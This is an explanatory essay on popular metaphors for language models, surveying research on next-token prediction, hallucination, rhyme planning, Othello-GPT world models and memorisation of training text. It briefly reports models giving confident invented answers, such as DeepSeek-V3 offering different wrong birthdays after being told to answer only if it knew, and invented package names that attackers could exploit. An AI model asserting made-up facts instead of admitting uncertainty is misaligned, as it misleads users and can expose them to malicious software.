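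Around the time of ChatGPT's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the same comparison as a criticism. He argued that newer models had improved mainly by absorbing more and longer sequences of words, and that they still lacked models of the world. In his view, they were "just trying to autocomplete our sentences", so making them larger would not make them reliable or truthful, a prediction that can be tested. Phrases such as "autocomplete on steroids", "glorified autocomplete", "spicy autocomplete" and the more technical "just a next-token predictor" express the same criticism without the supporting argument.

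### Harper, Piper and a reader's objection

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper argued in *The Atlantic* that AI is a con. According to Piper's reply in *The Argument*, Harper wrote that models "produce writing not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word follows another. Harper concluded that models understand nothing and never will, and later promoted the essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will transform employment in the short term. The description of the mechanism doesn't support that rebuttal, because the effect on jobs depends on how well and how cheaply these systems do paid work.

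Piper called Harper's argument "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims about climate change that are rarely strictly false but mislead well-informed readers. Piper mainly objected that next-token prediction is only the first stage of training, and that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the later stages. The second claim overstates the role of later training. Yue and colleagues found that base models can solve many hard mathematics problems if they get enough attempts, and a few examples in the prompt can make base models behave much like assistants.

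Piper also pointed out that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request. Surprising text is the likely reply to such a request, so a good predictor should be able to write it, although this seems odd for a machine that produces the likeliest words.

A reader commented under the article that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. Fine-tuning shifts the probabilities, the reader wrote, and the hidden part of the prompt shifts them further. The reader is right about the mechanism, but "predictor" no longer means the same thing after reward training, because there is no actual next token to check the probabilities against.

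The reader also wrote that the base model holds almost all of the system's information. Even if so, base models can do more than the word "autocomplete" suggests. The 2023 Windows on Theory essay *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* compares two sizes of GPT-3, both without post-training. The version with 13 billion parameters had a loss of 1.97, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent. The version with 175 billion parameters had a loss of 1.73, or about 17.7 per cent. Accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers rose far more, from 9.2 to 94.2 per cent. Very little of the web depends on subtraction, so a model that learns to subtract barely improves its average prediction.

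### A training goal and what it produces

Scott Alexander accepts the reader's point about the mechanism but argues that it matters much less than people think. His Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) compares training with evolution. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a sum isn't thinking about having children. Training likewise selected weights that predict tokens well, but the calculation those weights perform may have little to do with which words tend to occur together, since the best way to predict the answer to a sum may be to work it out.

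The comparison with evolution is imperfect because a language model's calculation always ends in probabilities for the next token, whereas a person's work on a sum does not end in reproduction. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes both the model's output and how it was trained. But we can infer little from the form of the output about the computation that precedes it. Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

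Alexander's second argument is that people are predictors too. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Alexander calls this a very close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead contrasts people with language models, saying that people actively seek information rather than passively predict tokens. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, while a model in pretraining gets the same next piece of text regardless of what it predicted. Mitchell's objection is weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning to run searches, because their output affects what they receive next.

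People and models also give different answers when both have to guess the next word. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models' probabilities with the words people supplied for unfinished sentences. Even the best models gave too little probability to the human answers. Larger models' predictions were closer in meaning to those answers, partly because these models relied less on which words often appear together.

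Alexander's main conclusion is that a training goal doesn't reveal the method a model has learned, and this would hold even if the predictive coding theory of the brain turned out to be wrong. As one reader noted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, the argument only removes "just a next-token predictor" as a reason to deny that models think or understand, without showing that they do.

Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* argues the opposite, that people understand language models perfectly well. Its evidence is that the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of Python, and that commercial models differ from it only in scale and efficiency. But those 200 lines specify how a model learns and computes an output, not the values that billions of weights will have after training. Nobody can tell from the code whether a large model has memorized the answers to sums or calculates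 them.

### Likely answers are easier

Next-token prediction can still be a good guide to where models will fail. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict web text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including simple ciphers.

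A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 are common on the web because people use them to hide spoilers, and they appear over 100 times as often as shifts of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence encoded with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

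Accuracy also depended on how probable the correct output was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences, but only 13 per cent when they were improbable strings of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it was not. In one example, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 for a list of 29 letters; the number 29 occurs less often in text than 30.

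McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

If a system has mastered the cipher, only one message fits the coded text. The first factor on the right is zero for every other message, so the second makes no difference. If the system's grasp of the cipher is imperfect, several candidates remain, and the second factor favours the most familiar sentence. The researchers don't claim that models calculate the two factors separately. Because models read tokens and not letters, the researchers also checked whether the models could spell. GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 words correctly.

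They claimed that improbable answers are harder for language models, and said explicitly that they were not calling such tasks impossible. They mostly asked for an answer directly, without prompting the model to work step by step. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning first. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. The rarity of the task mattered much less than before. o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, although it used far more tokens than for ordinary acronyms. When the researchers made the sorting and cipher problems harder, o1 again did better on the common versions than on the rare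 ones.

Current models are far stronger than that version of o1, so the size of the effect has probably changed. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) suggests how written reasoning helps. It asked seven models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. When the models had to answer directly, they did little better than guessing, or worse, and relied heavily on the last few letters. This is close to what someone thinking of a phone keyboard would expect. When the models wrote out their thinking first, they gave almost equal weight to every position in the sequence.

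Such failures are also far from universal. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) included a simpler letter-counting test of six models. Overall accuracy was 80.3 per cent without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with extensive reasoning, and the two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition.

### Why false answers are likely

The autocomplete comparison also leads people to expect confident errors, because a keyboard suggests a word even when none fits well. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

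Piper recommends predicting that Claude will do what a very smart and motivated human would do. That rule would have failed for DeepSeek-V3, because such a person would have admitted that they didn't know.

Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to pretraining. A birthday follows no rule, so a model can learn it only by seeing it. Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. A long-established statistical method uses the share of items seen once to estimate the chance that the next item will be one not seen before. By that estimate, roughly one in five of the birthdays that come up next will probably be new. A model that has learned how often people state birthdays, but hasn't learned these particular ones, will fill in plausible dates.

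The formal result gives a lower limit on the error rate of a base model for facts of this kind:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *N* is the number of examples, and |*E*| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. The limit holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. With 100 million examples and an sr of 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model's error rate will be at least 18 per cent minus δ.

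The term δ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because rescaling probabilities that were systematically too high or too low would reduce the loss. A program that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a very poor model of text.

This result covers arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, which follow from rules. It also cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the novelty of the training data changed the rate of false statements as the theory predicts. *Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of the original theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. The theory defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain. Under that definition,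 a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The theory is therefore more useful for studying invented birthdays than for studying new discoveries.

Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, not to producing one word at a time. Their proof would also apply to a system that generated whole documents at once. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), does name next-word prediction as a source of the pressure to guess, presumably because developers fit models that way in practice.

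Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

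Someone who explains a language model's false answers by calling it autocomplete may assume that nobody can fix them. Kalai and colleagues argue that such answers are inevitable only for base models. Progress has been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of the software packages they named when writing code did not exist, depending on the model. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59 per cent in 2024. The five included smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, so the strongest systems of 2026 may do better.

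### Planning a rhyme

Autocomplete is a worse guide to what happens inside a model. Many people would assume that a system that outputs one word at a time also plans only one word at a time. If so, a model writing a rhyming couplet would start the second line without a planned ending and select a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The first line of one couplet ended in "it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

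The researchers then changed these features to see whether they affected the result. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the feature for "rabbit" made the model end the line with "habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound, the line ended with "jaguar". These interventions are better evidence than activity alone, because a feature could be active without affecting what the model writes.

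Other models may not plan in this way. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the line break. When Jacopin strengthened a chosen rhyme word at that point, the models wrote it as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. Jacopin also replaced all the internal activity at the line break with activity from a poem that rhymed differently. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

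Model size seems to matter. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the coming rhyme word from a model's activity at the line break, and the classifiers worked better on larger models. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced a 14-billion-parameter model and found a mixture of planning and improvisation. The model began the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features for the approaching end of a line became active and led it to a rhyme.

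This is all consistent with next-token prediction. A model that has already selected "rabbit" can better predict the words before it, and training rewards better predictions. The assumption that a model never looks beyond the next word is false for Claude 3.5 Haiku and roughly right for the small models that Jacopin tested, although all of them produce text one token at a time.

### Counting towards a line break

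Anthropic's researchers also studied how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. But word statistics help little, because the model has to track how many characters the line already contains and how many will fit.

Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten explains the result informally. A model could use a separate feature for each position in the line, but a 100-character line would need 100 features. It could also use a single quantity that grows with each character, but models can't distinguish its values finely enough. Claude does something in between and represents the count as a position along a spiral curve in a space of about six dimensions. To compare the current position with the width of the line, it in effect rotates one such curve against another.

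Training on next-token prediction produced a way of counting and comparing, which few people would guess from the phrase "predicts the next word". This is a narrow skill in one family of models, so it can't show how Claude handles a legal argument. But it does show that predicting a token need not mean looking up which words usually come next.

### Reasoning and harm

A system that produces one token at a time can do a great deal of calculation before each token and use its earlier tokens as working notes. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's R1-Zero far better at mathematics without changing this mechanism. Since the mechanism was the same before and after, it can't explain the improvement, and it isn't a reason to expect failure either. People may still reserve the word "reasoning" for conscious thought, but that doesn't help predict which problems a model will solve.

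A text predictor can do harm when other software acts on the text it produces. While writing the reply to Harper, Piper asked Claude to find a base model that would run on a work laptop, and within five minutes Claude had downloaded and installed GPT-2. Claude produced every command as a series of tokens, and the software around it carried out those commands and could have carried out a damaging one just as easily.

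Prediction errors can also cause harm without any intention or plan on the model's part. If models keep inventing the same package name, an attacker can publish malicious software under that name. A programmer who trusts the model's suggestion, or an agent that installs packages automatically, will then run the attacker's code.

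## Comparisons with copying: parrots, blurry images and databases

The autocomplete comparison concerns how a chatbot produces text. People who compare a chatbot to a parrot, a blurry photograph or a database are making a claim about where the text comes from. They are saying that the system repeats, remixes or looks up what others have written. Lin notes that models can reproduce boilerplate and famous passages, but argues that most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources, so one has to check whether a particular passage is a copy.

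### The original parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily Bender with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Its subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and most of the paper is about the drawbacks of large models. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year.

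"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a huge collection of web text is not representative. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training data by following links that Reddit users had posted, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make this worse. One widely used dataset leaves out every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex, which also removes pages written by and for LGBTQ people. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as developers can document.

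The parrot appears in a passage about why people find generated text meaningful. Readers automatically form an idea of who wrote a text and what that person meant. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model has no such intent and call it "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". They warn that people will trust fluent text for which nobody is accountable. One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

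Much of this critique would stand even if models understood everything they wrote, because Reddit's users would still be mostly young men and a fluent mistranslation would still be hard to spot. The paper also treats the copying of training data as a separate risk, mainly to privacy. Some people now use "stochastic parrot" to mean that chatbots only repeat existing sentences, which the paper did not claim.

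### The octopus

For the claim about meaning, the 2021 paper relies on an earlier argument. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window in a room. Understanding the sentence means getting from the expression to that intent. A model trained only on text receives the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller argue that it has no way to learn the relation between them.

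They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A sent similar messages, and A finds this meaningful because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus would fail here, since a useful answer requires connecting words to things.

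They make the same point about programming. They argue that a model trained only on Java code can't learn to work out a program's output, because it never sees what the programs do when they run.

The argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller exclude models that learn from text paired with photographs, for example. They also concede that Java code on the web includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner that could recognise these tests would have "partial grounding". Developers now use such tests as rewards in training, so many current systems fall at least partly outside the argument. However, passing a test only connects code with its results and does not connect a word such as "coconut" with the object it refers to.

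If the argument is right, systems within its scope will eventually use language differently from someone who understands it. In 2019 Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. They were trained on a great deal of text about bears, whereas the octopus knew only one correspondence, but Bender and Koller held that the amount of text makes no difference.

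Bender and Koller's discussion of translation shows why such results may not end the argument. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could make the same inference about any task a model succeeds at, and each time they do, the claim that models lack meaning becomes less useful for predicting what models can't do.

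### A board inside a game model

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it has learned anything besides which forms go together. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of a board.

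After the model was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that used Othello-GPT's internal activity to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. Because a probe might compute the board state itself, the researchers also tried probes on a version of the model with random weights, and these misclassified about 26.2 per cent.

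To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour, then let the model continue. If the model used the board, its predictions should now fit the altered position, even though the list of moves was the same. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, against 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could produce.

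In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a model trained to predict Othello moves represented the board more simply than previously thought. Very simple probes had failed to distinguish black discs from white, but they worked when trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. This makes sense because the model predicts moves for both sides in turn.

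These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn the hidden situation behind a sequence of symbols by predicting the next one, and that it can use what it has learned. "Haphazardly stitching together" is a poor description of that. But a list of Othello moves fully determines the board, while a conversation rarely determines its surroundings. The model also has no connection to actual discs, so Bender and Koller could accept every result and still deny that the model has learned meaning in their sense.

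A model can predict well without having an accurate internal picture of what it predicts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes in New York. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but the street map implied by their predictions contained roads that don't exist, and they performed badly when given detours. Evidence about the internal representations of commercial language models is piecemeal. Claude keeps a usable count of the characters in a line, for instance, but that is little evidence of how it represents a city or a disease.

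### What test scores can't settle

*Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) contains an interview in which Bender looks back on the "stochastic parrot" metaphor. By then the 2021 paper had more than 8,000 citations, and the American Dialect Society had chosen the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Bender says the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind.

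One interviewer objects that chatbots produce new sentences. Bender replies that "stochastic" already covers this, because the system parrots at random according to a probability distribution rather than word for word. This is a fair account of the original phrase, but it means that producing new text can't count as evidence against calling the system a parrot. The remaining claim is that the system handles only the form of language.

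Bender also dislikes the word "hallucination", partly because it implies perception and partly because it suggests that the system is usually right. In Bender's view, a model only computes a likely next word, and any true or useful result is by chance. The claim about chance is wrong in the usual sense of the word. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics because its training rewarded correct answers. The weaker claim that nothing in the mechanism guarantees a true answer is correct.

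The dispute is also about what "understanding" means, so people may agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it understands. If understanding requires communicative intent, a perfect exam score can't show that a model understands, because the score measures only the answers. People who use "understanding" to mean the ability to apply information correctly across many tasks will treat the same score as direct evidence of it. Accountability is a separate question from both performance and understanding. A chatbot can't be held responsible for its medical advice, even when the advice is correct, and whether its maker is responsible depends on contracts and laws.

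Bender objects, partly on moral grounds, to the reply "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted on Twitter. Bender argues that "parrot" is a description when applied to a language model but dehumanising when applied to people. Bender also says fluent text is so persuasive because people who know a language always take in form and meaning together, so they find it hard to notice when only the form is there. That could make readers overrate a chatbot whether or not it understands anything, which is a good reason to judge its answers by checking them.

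### A photocopier that changed the numbers

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) begins *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* with a German construction company that copied a floor plan in 2013. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. The photocopier saved space by storing similar-looking patches of an image only once, so it stored a single label for all three rooms. Staff would have distrusted a blurred number, but the incorrect ones were clearly legible.

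Compression is lossless if one can restore the original exactly and lossy otherwise. JPEG, a common format for photographs, is lossy. Chiang asks readers to imagine squeezing all the text on the web into one per cent of the space and then asking the resulting file questions. The answers would contain the gist of the text but not its exact words, and plausible inventions would fill the gaps. In Chiang's account, a chatbot's false answers are compression artifacts like the labels on the floor plan.

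The proportions in the blurry-image comparison are about right. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and its 15 trillion training tokens would come to around 60 terabytes at four characters per token. The parameters are therefore a little over one per cent of the size of the text.

The blurry-image comparison also leads people to expect the kind of error that models make. Someone who thinks of a blurry copy that looks sharp will check names, dates and figures, the details that models most often invent. The autocomplete comparison gives people less reason to check, because a keyboard's wrong suggestions are usually obvious.

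### Why prediction is compression

The link between language models and compression is more than a figure of speech. A good code gives short labels to common events and long labels to rare ones. The ideal length for an event of probability *p*, in bits (zeros and ones), is

$$\ell = -\log_2 p$$

An event with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/1024 takes 10 bits, because 1024 is ten 2s multiplied together. In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", the word "all" had a probability of 0.44 and would take about 1.2 bits, while "that", at 0.08, would take about 3.6.

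To compress a text in this way, the sender and the receiver both run the same model. At each step the model gives a probability for every possible token, and the sender transmits just enough bits to identify the one that comes next. The receiver decodes that token, adds it to the context and gets the same probabilities as the sender for the following step. Each token takes about as many bits as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, and the length of the compressed text is the sum of these.

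This sum is the training loss in different units. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the largest GPT-3 model's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 2.5 bits per token. A code that treated all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely would need 15.6 bits per token. Whenever pretraining reduces the loss, it therefore also improves compression.

Chiang discusses how compression might relate to understanding. The Hutter Prize rewards people for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia without loss. An ordinary zip file takes about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115. Marcus Hutter, who set up the prize, believes that the best compression requires understanding the text. For example, one could compress a file of a million worked sums by looking for repeated digits, but the smallest version would probably be a calculator program, which would also solve sums that were never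 in the file.

### Where the photograph misleads

Chiang doubted that language models had learned the rules of arithmetic. GPT-3 correctly answered only 10 per cent of additions and subtractions with five-digit numbers and seemed not to carry the 1, so Chiang concluded that it had learned a superficial approximation. That was a reasonable conclusion about GPT-3, but it is a poor guide to models that now solve competition mathematics. Even GPT-3 could not have copied most of its correct answers, because, as Chiang pointed out, they were not on the web.

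The JPEG comparison also leaves out generalization. A JPEG of one photograph doesn't help anyone see another, and if a quarter of the picture is missing, nobody can recover it from the file. Othello-GPT was trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, yet it still played those games legally, so it had learned something that applied outside its training data.

Chiang compares a chatbot's writing to interpolation, in which a program fills in a missing pixel with the average of its neighbours. ChatGPT's account of losing a sock in the dryer, in the style of the Declaration of Independence, does read like something halfway between two kinds of text. But averaging works for photographs because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. In Othello, changing one move can flip a whole row of discs and change which moves are legal, so averaging two similar games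 would be useless.

Chiang's essay includes a test for when its analogy would stop applying. Repeatedly saving a JPEG degrades it, and Chiang expected the same of models trained on other models' output. If models began to write text good enough to train new ones, the comparison with lossy compression would no longer hold. Developers now routinely train models on generated text, as when they distil a strong model's reasoning into a smaller one. They usually select the text first, for instance by keeping only solutions with the right answer, and resaving a JPEG involves no comparable selection. Chiang's warning still applies to generated text that nobody checks.

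The comparison to a blurry photograph also understates how exactly models can copy. They can reproduce some passages word for word while retaining almost nothing specific of others, so Chiang was wrong to write that anyone who looks for an exact sequence in the compressed web will only ever find an approximation.

### Measuring memorisation

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form, and the passage is extracted when it appears in the model's output. A model can therefore memorise a passage that nobody ever manages to extract.

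The standard test for copying takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with the other 50, which is about 37 words. A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence, although any competent writer of English will sometimes produce the same five words as a novelist. If a model gave every token a probability of 90 per cent, it would still produce all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time. At 17.7 per cent, which corresponds to GPT-3's average loss, the chance would be about 3 in 10³⁸.

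Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, applied several versions of this test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in that data. The simplest version checks only the text the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. Another counts a passage if the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

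| Test | Exact match | Up to five tokens changed, added or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least 1 in 1,000 attempts | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest figure is four times the lowest for the same model and the same passages, so readers can learn little from an extraction rate without knowing how it was measured. The figures in the bottom row are lower bounds. Rates were close to zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training, and they rose with model size. Each test began by giving the model 50 tokens of the original, so none of the figures measures how much of a chatbot's ordinary output is copied.

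Averages also hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorised nearly all of a few books, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. The researchers could generate almost all of the *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. Why models memorise some texts and not others is only partly understood. The study used models without chat training, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, also obtained long, nearly exact passages of some books from commercial chatbots. They obtained far less from most of the books they tried.

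Counting short matches can make memorisation look far more common than it is. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should always compare training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. When they reduced the required match to 10 tokens, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54 per cent of passages from its training data, but also 1.84 per cent of passages from newer Wikipedia articles. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable writing. In an extreme case, a model given the prompt "Repeat after me" copies new and old text equally well.

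The same comparison can reveal memorisation that would never show up in a chat. Llama 3.1 70B assigned such low probabilities to unseen 50-token passages from books that the researchers could set the threshold for memorisation between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage just above that threshold has left a trace in the weights, but no one could prompt the model often enough to see it produce the passage. The researchers therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

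Cooper's note on misconceptions responds to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper published the note because people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the paper. The paper's measure counted any run of five words that matched text anywhere in the book, such as "two cups on the table", and pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. For a book with 300 excerpts, that is 30,000 outputs and about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Cooper, who has co-written several leading studies of extraction, accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real.

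In those lawsuits, authors describe models as giant copying machines, while companies say the models contain only statistical correlations. Neither description fits a model that has memorised almost all of one novel and hardly any of another, however courts rule on whether its weights are legally a copy.

### Weights, databases and web searches

Many people imagine that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. A database stores each record in a particular place. A query returns the record unchanged, or returns no result if the record doesn't exist. An administrator can correct or delete one record without affecting the others.

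A model has no separate record for each fact or book. The same weights contribute to every answer, and they produce probabilities for the next token whether or not the training data contained the information. DeepSeek-V3 invented dates for Kalai's birthday, whereas a database that lacked the date would have returned nothing. Removing a memorised novel is also difficult, because the weights that help to reproduce it are also used to write everything else.

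A language model's output can vary even when it has memorised a text, whereas a database returns the same stored words every time. The 2026 extraction study by Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 1 13B, which had been trained on *The Great Gatsby*. Given the start of a passage from the novel, the model had a 14.3 per cent chance of continuing with Fitzgerald's exact words. It had a 14.8 per cent chance of producing a slightly altered version, and a 6.7 per cent chance of producing another.

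When a chatbot searches the web, the results enter the model's context, so the reply can draw on and link to pages whose content isn't in the weights. The model still generates the reply token by token, so it can misquote a page it has just received. Users still have to open the linked page to check whether it supports what the chatbot wrote.

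## Comparisons with spreadsheets and other ordinary software

People who call a language model a spreadsheet may mean that it consists of tables of numbers. They may also mean that it is a tool with no more of a mind than office software. In *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, the economist Brad DeLong uses the comparison to predict that language models will matter to the economy about as much as Excel did. None of these claims implies the others. For example, a program made of tables of numbers could transform an economy or be commercially useless, whether or not it was conscious.

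### 577 tables

IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) describes GPT-3 as 577 spreadsheets with a small number in every cell. The largest is the vocabulary table, and the other 576 form the model's 96 layers. Each layer has four square tables, with 12,288 rows and columns, and two rectangular ones with one side four times as long. That makes 12 × 12,288² numbers per layer, or about 1.81 billion. With the vocabulary table, the total is about 174.6 billion, close to GPT-3's official 175 billion. IBM acknowledges that its count is inexact because it omits a table that helps the model track word order.

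The arithmetic in these tables is simple. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Suppose cells A1 to A3 of a spreadsheet hold the inputs 1, 2 and −1, and cells B1 to B3 hold the weights 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5:

$$1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.25 + (-1) \times (-0.5) = 1.5$$

A common choice of function is the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. The neuron then fits into one formula, `=MAX(0, SUMPRODUCT(A1:A3, B1:B3))`, which returns 1.5. If the third input were 3 instead of −1, the sum would be −0.5 and the output 0.

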